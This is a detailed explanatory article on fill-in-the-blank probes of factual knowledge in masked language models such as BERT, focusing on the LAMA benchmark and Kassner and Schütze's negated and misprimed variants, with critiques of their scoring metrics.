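# Negated and Misprimed Fill-in-the-Blank Tests of Factual Knowledge in Masked Language Models

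## What fill-in-the-blank tests measure in a masked language model

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict words by training on large amounts of text. One way to find out which facts it has learned is to give it a statement with one word blanked out, such as "Paris is the capital of [MASK]", and see which word it fills in. Researchers call these statements cloze questions, after the cloze test, a fill-in-the-blank exercise that teachers also give their pupils. Wilson Taylor introduced the cloze test in 1953 to measure how readable a text is.

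Fill-in-the-blank tests suit masked language models especially well, because these models are trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides of them. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa is a later model of the same design. GPT and Llama are left-to-right models, which learn to predict the next word from the words before it.

### How BERT fills a blank

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained their model on about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. It then picks 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, and the model has to predict what each of them originally was. In 80% of these cases the marker [MASK] takes the token's place. In another 10% a random token does, and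 in the last 10% the original stays where it is. The reason for this complication is that the marker never turns up when people adapt BERT to other tasks, and Devlin and colleagues wanted to soften the mismatch. (Cloze questions do contain the marker, so they stay closer to the training conditions than most uses of BERT.)

Suppose the hidden word is "Florence" in "Dante was born in Florence in the year 1265". The network represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-base and 24 in BERT-large. In every layer, each position can draw on all the others, to its left and to its right. At the end, the network converts the list at the blank into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

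$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_w$ is the score of word $w$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's parameters (110 million in BERT-base, 340 million in BERT-large) to make the word that was masked more probable.

This procedure rewards good predictions about text and rewards truth only indirectly. Since a lot of text is true, a model that gets better at predicting hidden words in sentences about Dante will probably learn to connect Dante with Florence. The model can't leave the blank empty, because its probabilities have to add up to one. Some word always gets the highest probability, even when the question is about a person who never appeared in the training text.

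### From a database entry to a question

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned this into a large test of factual knowledge called LAMA, for "language model analysis". They took most of their facts from knowledge bases, which are databases that store each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, one triple records that Francesco Bartolomeo Conti (subject) was born in (relation) Florence (object).

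For each relation of this kind, the researchers wrote a template by hand, here "[X] was born in [Y]". Replacing X with the subject and Y with the marker gives the cloze question "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in [MASK]." BERT-large then ranks the candidate words by probability. Its top five for Conti were Rome and Florence at about 17% each, Naples at 15%, Milan at 9% and Bologna at 8%. The answer counted as wrong because Rome ranked first.

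LAMA has four sources. Google-RE contains facts about people that annotators extracted by hand from Wikipedia, and LAMA uses three of its relations: place of birth, date of birth and place of death. T-REx is much larger and covers 41 relations from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, with at most 1,000 facts for each. ConceptNet supplies common-sense statements such as "Ravens can fly". For these, the researchers took an existing sentence that contained both subject and object and hid the object, so they needed no general template. SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages, and the researchers reworded 305 of them by hand, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by [MASK]."

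All the answers are single tokens, because Petroni and colleagues thought that letting a model produce several would bring in extra settings that obscure the measurement. They also had every model choose from the same list of about 21,000 words, which were the ones in all the tested models' vocabularies. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), whose later test *BEAR* tries to repair LAMA's weaknesses, found that the version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters splits 32% of the names of 194 United Nations member countries into several tokens, so the single-token limit excludes these names, including "Togo".

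### The score and what it showed

The main score is precision at 1, the share of questions for which the model's top answer is the correct one. Petroni and colleagues computed it separately for each relation and then averaged over the relations, so a relation with few questions weighs as much as one with many. On Google-RE, for instance, BERT-large scored 16.1% for places of birth, 1.4% for dates of birth and 14.0% for places of death, which makes 10.5% overall. A looser version, precision at 10, gives credit if the correct word is anywhere among the top ten. (The name is slightly unfortunate. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, a paper on feeding BERT extra information about people and things, use "hits" instead, since "precision" has another meaning in research on search engines.)

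| Source | Questions | BERT-large | Most frequent answers | Purpose-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 10.5% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 32.3% | 22.0% | 33.8% |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 19.2% | 4.8% | – |
| SQuAD | 305 | 17.4% | – | 37.5% |

In the last column, the competitor for Google-RE and T-REx was a program that extracts triples from sentences. Petroni and colleagues gave it sentences that expressed the tested facts and helped it match names to database entries. BERT-large had no such help and no extra training for the task, yet it scored higher on Google-RE and only slightly lower on T-REx. For SQuAD, the competitor was DrQA, a question-answering system that can look things up in Wikipedia. DrQA scored far higher than BERT-large on precision at 1, but the gap was smaller on precision at 10, where DrQA scored 63.5% and BERT-large 57.1%.

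The paper concluded from these results that language models trained on ever more text "might become a viable alternative" to knowledge bases that programs extract from text. The idea was attractive because a language model needs no fixed list of relations and no human annotators, and a user can query it in ordinary sentences.

The column of most frequent answers shows the best score a model can get on T-REx by ignoring the subject and giving the same answer to every question about a relation. This strategy scores 22.0%, only about ten points below BERT-large. It works so well because some answers are much more common than others. Wiland and colleagues found that "Antarctica" is the correct answer to 72% of the questions about which continent a place is on, since Wikidata lists many small Antarctic islands. BERT-large's accuracy also varies widely between kinds of relation. It reached 74.5%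 where each subject has one object and each object one subject, as with countries and capitals, but only 24.3% where both sides can have several partners, as with countries that share a border.

Petroni and colleagues regarded their scores as a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge, because a differently worded template might recover facts that theirs missed. Wording does affect accuracy. When Wiland and colleagues replaced "The capital of [X] is [Y]" with a sentence about where a state has its governmental seat, BERT-base's accuracy on that relation fell by roughly 80%. But a score can also be too high if some correct answers come from chance or from a clue in the question.

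BERT recalls few facts by current standards. *BEAR* compares masked and left-to-right models on equal terms. It writes out the complete statement with each possible answer ("The capital of Uganda is Kampala", "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu") and checks which version a model rates as most probable. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) measured BEAR scores of 19.3% for BERT-large and 62.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, a left-to-right model with more than twenty times as many parameters. Size accounts for much of the difference. Among models of similar size, Wiland and colleagues found that the masked ones scored slightly higher.

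### Recall, association and guesswork

Petroni and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly filled in the blank in a sentence expressing that fact. By this definition, a model knows that Dante was born in Florence if it predicts "Florence" as the missing word. They cautioned that BERT-large may not have gotten its good results "for the right reasons", since it could have learned from the training text only which subjects and objects tend to occur together.

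At least three processes can lead to the same correct word, including factual recall and word association. In factual recall, the model fills the blank using an association it learned in training between the subject, the relation and the answer. In word association, "Dante" makes "Florence" more probable because the two names often appear near each other, whatever the sentence says about them. Dante was born in Florence but died in Ravenna, so a model that had learned only the link between the names would give "Florence" as both his birthplace and his place of death.

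A model can fill in a blank correctly without knowing anything about the subject. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2024) gives the example of the children's author Astrid Lindgren. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it stored her birthplace, or because her name sounds Swedish. It may also favor "London" after "was born in" for any name, because the two often appear together in the training text. Sometimes a model just picks a word of the right type, such as a city where the sentence calls for one, and happens to be right. BERT-large's candidates for Conti's birthplace were all Italian cities, which would be expected whether the model had partial knowledge of him or relied only on his name.

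Poerner and colleagues compare the test to a quiz in which a contestant claims to know many facts. Asked for the native language of the actor Jean Marais, the contestant correctly answers French. Asked about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding surname, the contestant wrongly answers Italian. The score is 50%, but the second answer suggests that the first may also have been a guess based on the name. BERT-base gave these same two answers. LAMA alone cannot distinguish remembering facts from guessing based on names, because such guesses are correct for most people in it.

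The probability a masked model assigns to its answer does not reliably show whether the model recalled that particular fact or guessed. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large was more often right when its top word had a high probability. But in the tests by Kissling and colleagues, BERT-large's confidence in its chosen answer differed from its actual accuracy by about 45 percentage points on average, and masked models as a group were badly overconfident. Part of this may come from the scoring, which has to calculate a probability for a whole sentence from a model that never learned to produce one.

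### Changing the question

Another approach is to alter the question and check whether the answer changes. Software engineers test programs this way when they cannot look inside them, and Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted the practice to language software in *Beyond Accuracy*. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the output, while in a directional expectation test the change should shift the output in a predictable way. Neither test requires knowing the correct answer to the altered question. This is useful with negation, because "Birds cannot [MASK]" has many acceptable answers, but a wrong one is easy to name.

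Such changes help because recall and association should produce different results. If a model combines a stored fact with the meaning of the sentence, adding "not" should change its answer, and adding a stray word in front should have no effect. If the model relies on an association between "birds" and "fly", its answer should stay the same when "not" is added, because both words are still there. But a stray word may well change the answer to something associated with that word.

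In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019; final version 2020) changed the LAMA questions in two ways. The negated version inserts "not" or a similar word, so that "Birds can [MASK]" becomes "Birds cannot [MASK]". The misprimed version puts a wrong answer before the question, as in "Talk? Birds can [MASK]". BERT-large's top answer was "fly" for both the original and the negated question, and "talk" for the misprimed one. Kassner and Schütze took results like these as a sign of "relatively shallow pattern matching" rather than the recall others had seen.

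The answers alone don't establish that reading. A model could store the fact that birds fly, just as a knowledge base would, and still handle "not" poorly. Its failure on the negated question would then show a weakness in understanding language and be little evidence about what facts it stores. The misprimed question is ambiguous in a similar way. The model may have filled the blank with "talk" because it had no competing fact about birds, or because a word that has just appeared in the input can outweigh a fact the model did store.

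## Negated questions: the 2020 experiment and how it was scored

In the negation half of their July 2020 paper, Kassner and Schütze gave five models 42,867 LAMA questions, each in a plain and a negated version, and compared the two answers. They assumed that a model that understands negation would not give the same word both times, and concluded that the models fail to distinguish the two kinds of question. Their figures are more mixed than the bird example suggests.

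### Inserting "not"

Most LAMA questions come from templates, so editing one template negates every question for that relation. The copy of *LAMA* on Hugging Face lists the plain and negated templates side by side. "[X] is a legal term in [Y]" became "[X] is not a legal term in [Y]", and "[X] (born [Y])" became "[X] (not born [Y])", which is unnatural English. The researchers edited the templates for all 41 T-REx relations and all three Google-RE relations by hand, and they reworded the SQuAD questions one at a time. The negated version of a SQuAD question about the color used to mark the 50th Super Bowl ends "the [MASK] color was not used". Because the "not" comes after the blank, BERT can use it when filling the blank, but a left-to-right model can't.

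ConceptNet was harder, because its questions are separate sentences of many different shapes. The researchers kept only sentences of at most four tokens and sentences containing certain phrases, such as "is a type of" or "is made of". A program then negated these with the help of a handmade dictionary of verbs. This left 2,996 of the 11,458 ConceptNet questions. (Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated LAMA*, the first version of the paper, gave a total of 51,329 negated questions, a figure that includes all 11,458.)

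The test is less varied than one would expect from its size. Of its 42,867 questions, 39,566 (92%) come from T-REx and Google-RE, which use only 44 templates. A template that reads badly with "not" added can therefore affect a thousand answers, or almost three thousand for places of birth.

Only two of the five models, BERT-base and BERT-large, are masked language models. Transformer-XL is a left-to-right model. The other two are the original ELMo and a version trained on more text. ELMo is an older design that reads text with a separate network for each direction.

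### Two ways to compare the answers

There is no list of correct answers to the negated questions, so the researchers compared each model with itself. Top-answer overlap is the share of question pairs for which the plain and the negated question get the same top answer. Rank correlation takes in the whole vocabulary. For each question the model's probabilities put all the candidate words in order, and Spearman's rho measures how similar the two orders are:

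$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of words and $d_i$ is the number of places that word $i$ moves between the two lists. Rho is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The paper reports rho in percent.

| Source | Relation | Questions | BERT-large, rank correlation | BERT-large, overlap | Larger ELMo, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
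| Google-RE | place of birth | 2,937 | 88.3% | 20.1% | 22.9% |
| Google-RE | date of birth | 1,825 | 56.8% | 0.3% | 7.5% |
| Google-RE | place of death | 765 | 87.0% | 13.2% | 80.7% |
| T-REx | one-to-one | 937 | 47.2% | 22.7% | 56.5% |
| T-REx | many-to-one | 20,006 | 84.8% | 45.0% | 89.4% |
| T-REx | many-to-many | 13,096 | 88.9% | 54.2% | 80.5% |
| ConceptNet | all | 2,996 | 88.6% | 31.3% | 53.5% |
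| SQuAD | all | 305 | 86.5% | 41.9% | 53.1% |

In a many-to-one relation, many subjects share an object, as many places share a continent. BERT-large's rank correlation is above 85% in five of the eight rows and just below it in a sixth. The overlap is much lower. Weighting each row by its number of questions gives about 42%, so BERT-large changed its top answer in more than half of all pairs. (This is only an estimate. The published figures are means, possibly over relations, as with LAMA's precision scores.)

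The same calculation gives 47% for BERT-base, 44% for Transformer-XL, 67% for the original ELMo and 75% for the larger one. The claim that negation makes no difference therefore fits ELMo much better than it fits BERT.

### What BERT-large answered

Kassner and Schütze listed the top three words for some questions, each with its natural log probability. A value of 0 means certainty, −0.5 means about 61% and −3 means about 5%.

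BERT-large gave "fly" a log probability of −0.5 (about 61%) for "Birds can [MASK]" and −0.3 (74%) for "Birds cannot [MASK]", so the "not" made "fly" more probable. It predicted "Cuba" with near certainty (−0.0) for both "Havana is the capital of [MASK]" and "Havana is not the capital of [MASK]". Negation lowered the probability of "Einstein" as the developer of the theory of relativity from 74% to 55%, but "Einstein" was still the top answer, far ahead of "Newton". The model also predicted "Plato" as the person Platonism is *not* named after, and "dog" as the type of thing a beagle is *not*.

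Adding "not" did change other answers. The model predicted "Toyota" as the owner of Lexus and "Ferrari" as a company that does not own it, which is a good answer. For "The capital of Azerbaijan is [MASK]", it predicted "Baku" with near certainty, and with "not" added, its top three words were "included", "mentioned" and "shown". The 2019 version describes a similar pattern for places of death, where "did not die in" produced "battle", "office" and "prison". The researchers thought these answers appropriate because people rarely write that somebody did not die in New York but do write that somebody did not die in prison.

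A changed answer can also be false. BERT-large completed "Cat requires [MASK]" with "feeding" and "Cat does not require [MASK]" with "food". The top answer is different, so the pair counts in the model's favor, even though cats do require food. In another case, BERT-large gave "Rome" as the birthplace of the Belgian comics author Marvano and "Italy" as a place where he was not born. The second answer contradicts the first, so it is true only by accident.

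A repeated answer can also be true. If a model wrongly gives "Rome" as the place where somebody died, "Rome" is a correct answer to where that person did not die. The repetition is still a sign that "not" had little effect. Since BERT-large gets most of the original LAMA questions wrong, a good part of its overlap probably consists of wrong answers repeated on the negated ones.

Overlap also doesn't measure how much the probabilities change. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021) gives an example about the writer Charles Nodier. BERT-base gave "Paris" a probability of about 26% as the place where Nodier died, and about 9% as the place where he did not die. "Paris" was the top answer both times, even though its probability fell by almost two thirds.

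### How much a high rank correlation means

Rank correlation hardly depends on the top answer. Suppose a model ranks LAMA's list of about 21,000 words for a plain question and then for its negation, and the only change is that the top word moves to last place while the others stay in order. The model now ranks its old answer as the least likely word, but rho is still 0.9997, because one word among thousands has very little influence on the sum in the formula.

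A high correlation is also partly desirable. "Dante was born in" and "Dante was not born in" both call for a place or a year, so thousands of verbs and adjectives belong near the bottom of both lists. Keeping these words in the same order does not show a failure to understand "not".

The high correlations between plain and negated questions could arise if any two questions with the same template produced nearly the same ranking of answers. To test this, Kassner and Schütze also computed the rank correlation for pairs of plain questions that share a template but have different answers, such as "Einstein born in [MASK]" and "Newton born in [MASK]". These control pairs generally had lower correlations than the plain and negated pairs. The two exceptions were the one-to-one relations in T-REx and the dates of birth, where the correlation between plain and negated questions was itself low.

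The control is good evidence that inserting "not" usually changes the ranking less than replacing one person with another. This supports the claim that negation has a small effect on the list as a whole, which is weaker than the paper's headline claim. The control can't show that the answer stayed the same, and the overlap figures show that it often didn't.

The two exceptions are not evidence of understanding either. BERT-large gets nearly all birth dates wrong, so most of the years it predicts are guesses. A small change to the prompt can replace one guess with another, and the odd wording "(not born [MASK])" is a fairly large change. An overlap of 0.3% is what we would expect from a model that lacks this information.

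### Counting the forbidden answer

Later researchers used a third score, the negated error rate, which is the share of negated questions whose top answer is the word that makes the plain statement true. "Cuba" counts as an error for "Havana is not the capital of [MASK]", while "Spain", "Nicaragua" and "included" do not. This avoids one flaw of top-answer overlap, which penalizes a model for giving the same wrong answer to the plain and negated versions of a question.

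Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, report both this score and precision at 1 on the plain questions. They focused mainly on retraining the models but also tested the ordinary versions, which scored as follows on T-REx. The last column, added here, gives the ratio of the two figures.

| Model | Precision at 1, plain questions | Negated error rate | Ratio |
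|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.48% | 22.31% | 0.76 |
| BERT-large | 30.02% | 24.88% | 0.83 |
| RoBERTa-base | 11.93% | 11.36% | 0.95 |
| RoBERTa-large | 15.48% | 14.32% | 0.93 |

The BERT-base figures agree well with those of Hosseini and colleagues, who had measured 29.10% and 21.42%.

RoBERTa-large has a lower negated error rate than BERT-large (14% against 25%), but this doesn't by itself show that it handles negation better, because it also answers only half as many plain questions correctly. A model that doesn't associate Lexus with Toyota is unlikely to give "Toyota" as the company that does not own Lexus, even if it ignores the "not". A model that filled every blank with "the" would have a negated error rate of zero. Rezaei and Blanco also warn that a model can reach 0% by answering negated questions at random.

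Dividing by precision corrects for this to some extent, and it reverses the comparison. RoBERTa-large made 0.93 negated errors for every plain question it got right, and BERT-large made 0.83. It is tempting to read this as "RoBERTa-large repeats 93% of the facts it knows", but that is too simple. Let $P$ be the precision on plain questions and $E$ the negated error rate. Let $r$ be the share of correctly answered questions for which the model repeats the answer after "not", and $u$ the share of the remaining questions for which the forbidden word turns up only after "not". Then

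$$E = rP + u(1-P), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{E}{P} = r + u\,\frac{1-P}{P}$$

The ratio equals $r$ only if $u$ is zero, which it need not be. In the question about Conti's birthplace, "Rome" was only just ahead of the correct "Florence", so a small shift caused by "not" could put "Florence" first. This would count as a negated error, even though the model answered the plain question wrongly.

Such cases inflate the ratio more for a model with low precision, because it has more wrong answers to draw on and fewer right ones to divide by. If $u$ were 2% for both models, $r$ would be about 78% for BERT-large and 82% for RoBERTa-large. At 4%, BERT-large would have the higher figure. The ranking of the two models is therefore uncertain, though both probably repeat most of their correct T-REx answers. (Averaging adds some further error if the published percentages are means over relations, since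 the formula then holds exactly only within each relation.)

A cleaner method would be to negate only the questions a model answers correctly. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024) make this argument about a different kind of negation test in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*. They point out that if a model doesn't give a word in the affirmative version, leaving it out of the negated version doesn't show that the model understood "not". Their test keeps only items where the model gives the word in the affirmative version.

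In the 2020 experiment, BERT-large's overlap on T-REx was about 48%, weighted by questions. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly, and if it repeated about 83% of those answers, they account for roughly 25 of the 48 points. The other 23 points would have to come from the 70% it answered wrongly, so it would have repeated about a third of its wrong answers. This is a rough estimate from two separate experiments, but the gap is large enough to suggest that BERT-large repeats an answer after "not" far more often when the answer was right.

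This fits a suggestion by Kletz and colleagues that a model's stored factual knowledge may outweigh its ability to process negation. However, a strong word association between Havana and Cuba would produce the same pattern, and the figures can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Other sources, other error rates

The results on T-REx do not hold for the rest of LAMA. On Google-RE, BERT-large had a precision of 9.78% and a negated error rate of 2.04%, a ratio of 0.21. Negating questions about people's lives mostly moved its answers away from the right one, as with "did not die in battle". The wording of a few templates probably explains much of this.

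Rezaei and Blanco's SQuAD figures should be read with caution. For each of the four ordinary models, the error rate on negated questions and the precision on plain questions correspond to the same number of questions, out of a total of 304 in one case and 305 in the other. BERT-large's rates of 15.79% and 15.74% both correspond to 48 questions, and RoBERTa-base's 9.21% and 9.18% both correspond to 28. Four exact matches would be a surprising coincidence, and Hosseini and colleagues found a clear difference for BERT-base on the same source, with 13.53% precision and 8.61% errors.

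Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, counted how often models gave the same answer to the plain and negated versions of a question. On a small sample of 51 questions from negated LAMA, BERT-large did so 30 times and RoBERTa-large 32 times. For example, "A teacher is not most likely teaching at a [MASK]" still got "school". On a larger set of 2,926 questions, BERT-large repeated its answer in 33% of cases and RoBERTa-large in 35%.

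The larger set comes from *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis* (Jang, Mtumbuka and Lukasiewicz, 2022), which negated ConceptNet questions afresh. The paper counted an error whenever the model's top answer was a word that ConceptNet lists as completing the plain statement. BERT-large made this error on 13.3% of 3,360 questions. If a third of its answers were repeats, more than half of those repeats must have been words that ConceptNet does not list as correct. This is the weakness of the overlap score described above.

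Jang and colleagues also found that larger models erred more often than smaller ones of the same family. The error rate rose from 9.6% for BERT-base to 13.3% for BERT-large, and from 11.5% to 15.7% for the corresponding RoBERTa models. They took this as a warning against judging models by accuracy alone. Better recall would produce part of the increase, since a model that has learned more correct completions has more of them to repeat. But recall may not explain all of it. In Rezaei and Blanco's tests, the large models' precision on plain ConceptNet questions was about a fifth higher, while the error rates Jang and colleagues found were more than a third higher. The two sets of questions differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

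### What would count as a right answer?

"The capital of Azerbaijan is [MASK]" has one right answer, "Baku". If "not" is added before the mask, every other city is right. Words like "known" also fit, since "The capital of Azerbaijan is not known" is ordinary English, although it is false. An answer like "included" fails if the scorer expects a city, but passes if the scorer only checks for "Baku".

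Kletz and colleagues object that this imbalance makes the top answer a poor measure. When thousands of words are acceptable, a model can spread its probability thinly over them and still rank a single wrong word first. For the negated question about Charles Nodier, "Paris" remained the top answer even though all other words together had 91% of the probability.

A deeper mismatch, illustrated by Asher and Bhar, is that a masked model's probabilities for a blank cannot express how likely each negated statement is to be true. Suppose a model gives Paris 80%, Toulouse 15% and Marseille 5% as the capital of France. Then "The capital of France is not Paris" must logically have a probability of 20%, the same statement about Toulouse 85%, and the one about Marseille 95%. These add up to 200%, which is possible because several of the statements can be true together. But the probabilities for a single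 blank must add up to 100%, so the model can only use them to estimate which word a writer would have put there.

In the 2019 version, Kassner and Schütze noted that probabilities generally drop after negation, which suggested discarding answers below some threshold instead of accepting whatever word fills the blank. They found no threshold that worked, because correct and incorrect answers had probabilities in the same range. They saw this as a reason to prefer databases for question answering, since a database can return no answer.

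Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, argue that it is often appropriate to say "Birds cannot fly". Someone looking at an ostrich might use it as shorthand for "These are some birds that cannot fly", and someone else might say it to be corrected. Gubelmann and Handschuh suggest that people may have more occasions to say this than to say that birds cannot breastfeed, even though only the statement about breastfeeding is true as zoology. If they are right, "fly" could be a good prediction of the missing word even though it makes the sentence false as a statement about birds, and the model's mistake would be about the context in which the sentence is meant to be read.

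This objection is stronger for some questions than for others. It is much easier to imagine a text that says birds cannot fly than one that says Havana is not the capital of Cuba. Kassner and Schütze thought that the rarity of negated statements in training text was probably one reason for the poor results. They later trained a model on equal numbers of positive and negated sentences to test a related idea. Allyson Ettinger, working at about the same time with a small set of hand-built sentences, also found that BERT tends to ignore "not".

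Some sentences and their negations don't contradict each other. "Some adults are immature" and "Some adults are not immature" are both true, so a model that answers "immature" both times has made no mistake. Jang and colleagues left out one ConceptNet relation because of sentences like these.

Asher and Bhar propose a stricter idea of a good answer. They argue that negation normally brings to mind a set of relevant alternatives, so that "The capital of France is not Marseille" suggests that the capital is some other city. A suitable answer is false in the plain sentence but of the right kind, such as "Ferrari" for Lexus. They get such answers by taking a model's five most probable words for the plain question and reversing their order. For "The 1893 World's Columbian Exposition was not held in [MASK]", this changes the answer from "Chicago" to "Philadelphia". The method never repeats the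 top answer, and every result on the 51 questions was meaningful. But the procedure never gives the model the word "not", so a model that has learned nothing about negation can still get a perfect overlap score of zero.

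## Misleading first words: the mispriming experiment and its controls

In psychology, priming is the effect of one stimulus on how a person responds to the next. In a typical experiment, people see the word "dog" (the prime) and then decide as fast as they can whether "cat" (the target) is a real word. They tend to answer slightly faster than if the prime had been "table". *Positive mood enhances accessibility of unrelated concepts in the first language* summarizes the usual explanation, which is that memory links related concepts, so thinking of a dog partly activates the concept of a cat.

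*Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (2025) reports evidence of semantic priming from 25,163 people across 19 languages. The effect is usually small. In one experiment in *Revisiting novel word semantic priming*, people took an average of 526 milliseconds to recognize a familiar word after a related prime and 533 after an unrelated one.

Kassner and Schütze adapted priming to language models in the second half of their 2020 paper. BERT does the same amount of computation whatever its answer, so response times would not be a useful measure. They tested whether a misprime, such as "Talk?" in front of "Birds can [MASK]", caused the model to give a wrong answer where it had given a right one.

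### Four kinds of misprime

The experiment used 11,165 questions, all of which BERT-large answers correctly. The model's precision on the plain questions is therefore 100%, and the experiment measures how many percentage points it loses when a misprime comes first. Selecting questions this way avoids a weakness of the negated test, in which many of the repeated answers were wrong to begin with. Kassner and Schütze also reworded the questions about places of birth and death, for example to "born in the city of [MASK]", so that a country could no longer be a correct answer.

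A program generated the misprimes in four versions. For "Munich is located in [MASK]", they were as follows:

- **Version A** puts a random word in front: "Dinosaurs? Munich is located in [MASK]."
- **Version B** uses the correct answer to another question about the same relation: "Somalia? Munich is located in [MASK]."
- **Version C** uses a wrong answer that BERT-large itself ranked high for the plain question, as long as its probability was at least 30% lower than that of the correct answer: "Prussia? Munich is located in [MASK]."
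- **Version D** uses the same misprime as C but puts 20 short neutral sentences, such as "Good to know." and "What a surprise.", between it and the question.

The next table gives the loss in percentage points for each source. SQuAD has no version B because its questions don't belong to relations. The last row, added here, weights each figure by the number of questions.

| Source | Relation | Questions | A: random | B: same relation | C: high-ranked | D: C at a distance |
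|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | place of birth | 386 | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| Google-RE | date of birth | 25 | 72.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 88.0 |
| Google-RE | place of death | 88 | 14.8 | 47.1 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| T-REx | one-to-one | 661 | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| T-REx | many-to-one | 7,034 | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| T-REx | many-to-many | 2,774 | 26.6 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
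| ConceptNet | all | 146 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 |
| SQuAD | all | 51 | 33.3 | – | 68.6 | 60.8 |
| All | weighted | 11,165 | 22.8 | 48.5 | 59.9 | 44.1 |

(The ConceptNet group is much smaller than BERT-large's 19% accuracy on that source would suggest, so the researchers probably left out many of its questions.)

BERT-large loses more of its correct answers when the misprime is a more plausible answer. It loses more than a fifth of them even with a random word, about half with a word of the right kind, and 60% with a word to which it already gave a high probability.

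The effect of distance depends on the source. The 20 neutral sentences reduced the average loss from about 58 points to 41 on T-REx as a whole, but only from 99 to 98 on Google-RE. Kassner and Schütze write in their appendix that the added distance "did not lessen the effect of the prime much". That is accurate for birthplaces but not for the many-to-one relations in T-REx, where distance removed almost a third of the effect. Averaged over all questions, a tempting answer 20 sentences back caused a slightly smaller loss than a merely suitable one directly in front.

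Two summary figures in the paper look different when weighted by the number of questions. The paper reports that version C lowers precision by over 60% "in most cases". This is true of five of the eight rows, but those five contain only 696 of the 11,165 questions. The paper also reports that random words lower precision by an average of over 35 points less than version D does. That average counts every row equally, so 25 birth-date questions weigh as much as 7,034 many-to-one questions. Weighted by questions, the gap is about 21 points. T-REx supplies 94% of the questions, so the weighted averages mostly reflect T-REx.

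### Kiev, Cicero and the Quran

BERT-large correctly predicted "Moscow" as the birthplace of the Russian writer Anatoly Alexine with a probability of about 30%, and "Kiev" came second with about 20%. After the misprime "Kiev?", it predicted "Kiev" with near certainty, a much larger change than was needed to reverse the order of the two candidates. The model may simply have copied "Kiev" from the input. *Llama See, Llama Do*, a 2025 paper on larger models, uses the term "contextual entrainment" for the tendency to favor words that have already appeared.

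In the second example, the model correctly completes "Platonism is named after [MASK]" with "Plato". With "Cicero?" in front, its top answer is "Cicero", and "Plato" drops to second place. This error is striking because even a reader who had never heard of Platonism could guess the name from the word.

A misprime doesn't always change the answer. BERT-large completes "Quran is a [MASK] text" with "religious" even after "Secular?". On SQuAD, the source of this example, about a third of the correct answers remained correct in version C. Misprimes can also be wrong in different ways. "Cicero" is a plausible alternative to "Plato", since a doctrine might be named after either philosopher, whereas "secular" contradicts what the model associates with the Quran.

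A one-word question followed by a statement is odd English. Kassner and Schütze acknowledge that they could have written more natural misprimes by hand, but they chose automatic ones because a program can produce thousands. They give an example of a more natural misprime about Tancred, a leader of the First Crusade: "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of [MASK]". BERT fills the blank with "Antioch" instead of "Jerusalem", so the effect can occur in ordinary prose, though one example can't show how often.

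### What the comparison leaves out

Version C is a deliberately hard test because it places an answer that the model already ranks highly in front of the question. This answer need not be the model's second choice. For "Birds can [MASK]", the misprime was "talk", which ranked third, after "sing". The test is a good way to find out how easily someone trying to mislead BERT-large could do so. Versions A and B are better guides to how often an ordinary preceding word would mislead it.

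None of the four versions tests the model with only neutral text before the question. Kassner and Schütze included random words as a check on their measure, and concluded that the mere presence of a misprime does not confuse the model. But the 23-point loss in version A is not negligible, and its cause is unclear. "Dinosaurs?" introduces a new topic, but it also changes the length and form of the input. If putting "Okay." before the same questions cut the score by 15 points, most of the loss in version A would not be due to the new topic. Version D also lacks a control that keeps the 20 neutral sentences and removes the misprime. Those sentences may cause some errors by themselves, in which case the distant misprime accounts for only part of the 44-point loss.

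Starting from 100% also means the score can only fall. BERT-large answers some questions correctly by a small margin, as it did with Moscow, and almost any change to the input could reverse such an answer. The same change could also correct a wrong answer, but the experiment excludes the questions the model first got wrong. Because the score is precision, every new wrong answer lowers it, whether or not the model repeated the misprime.

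Some groups are too small for firm conclusions. The 72% loss for birth dates in version A is 18 of 25 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 86%. The losses for birthplaces are much more reliable because they come from 386 questions. On those questions, a random word lowers BERT-large's accuracy by 12 points, while a high-ranked wrong city lowers it nearly to zero. This pattern would be expected if many of the model's correct birthplaces were guesses, but it does not prove that they were.

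### Would people ignore the misprime?

Kassner and Schütze wrote that a human would ignore "Talk?" and answer from what she knows, with something like "fly". They did not test this on people, and no later study seems to have published human answers to misprimed LAMA questions. The assumption is plausible, since few people who know where Munich is would say "Prussia" just because they had read the word, at least if they had time to think.

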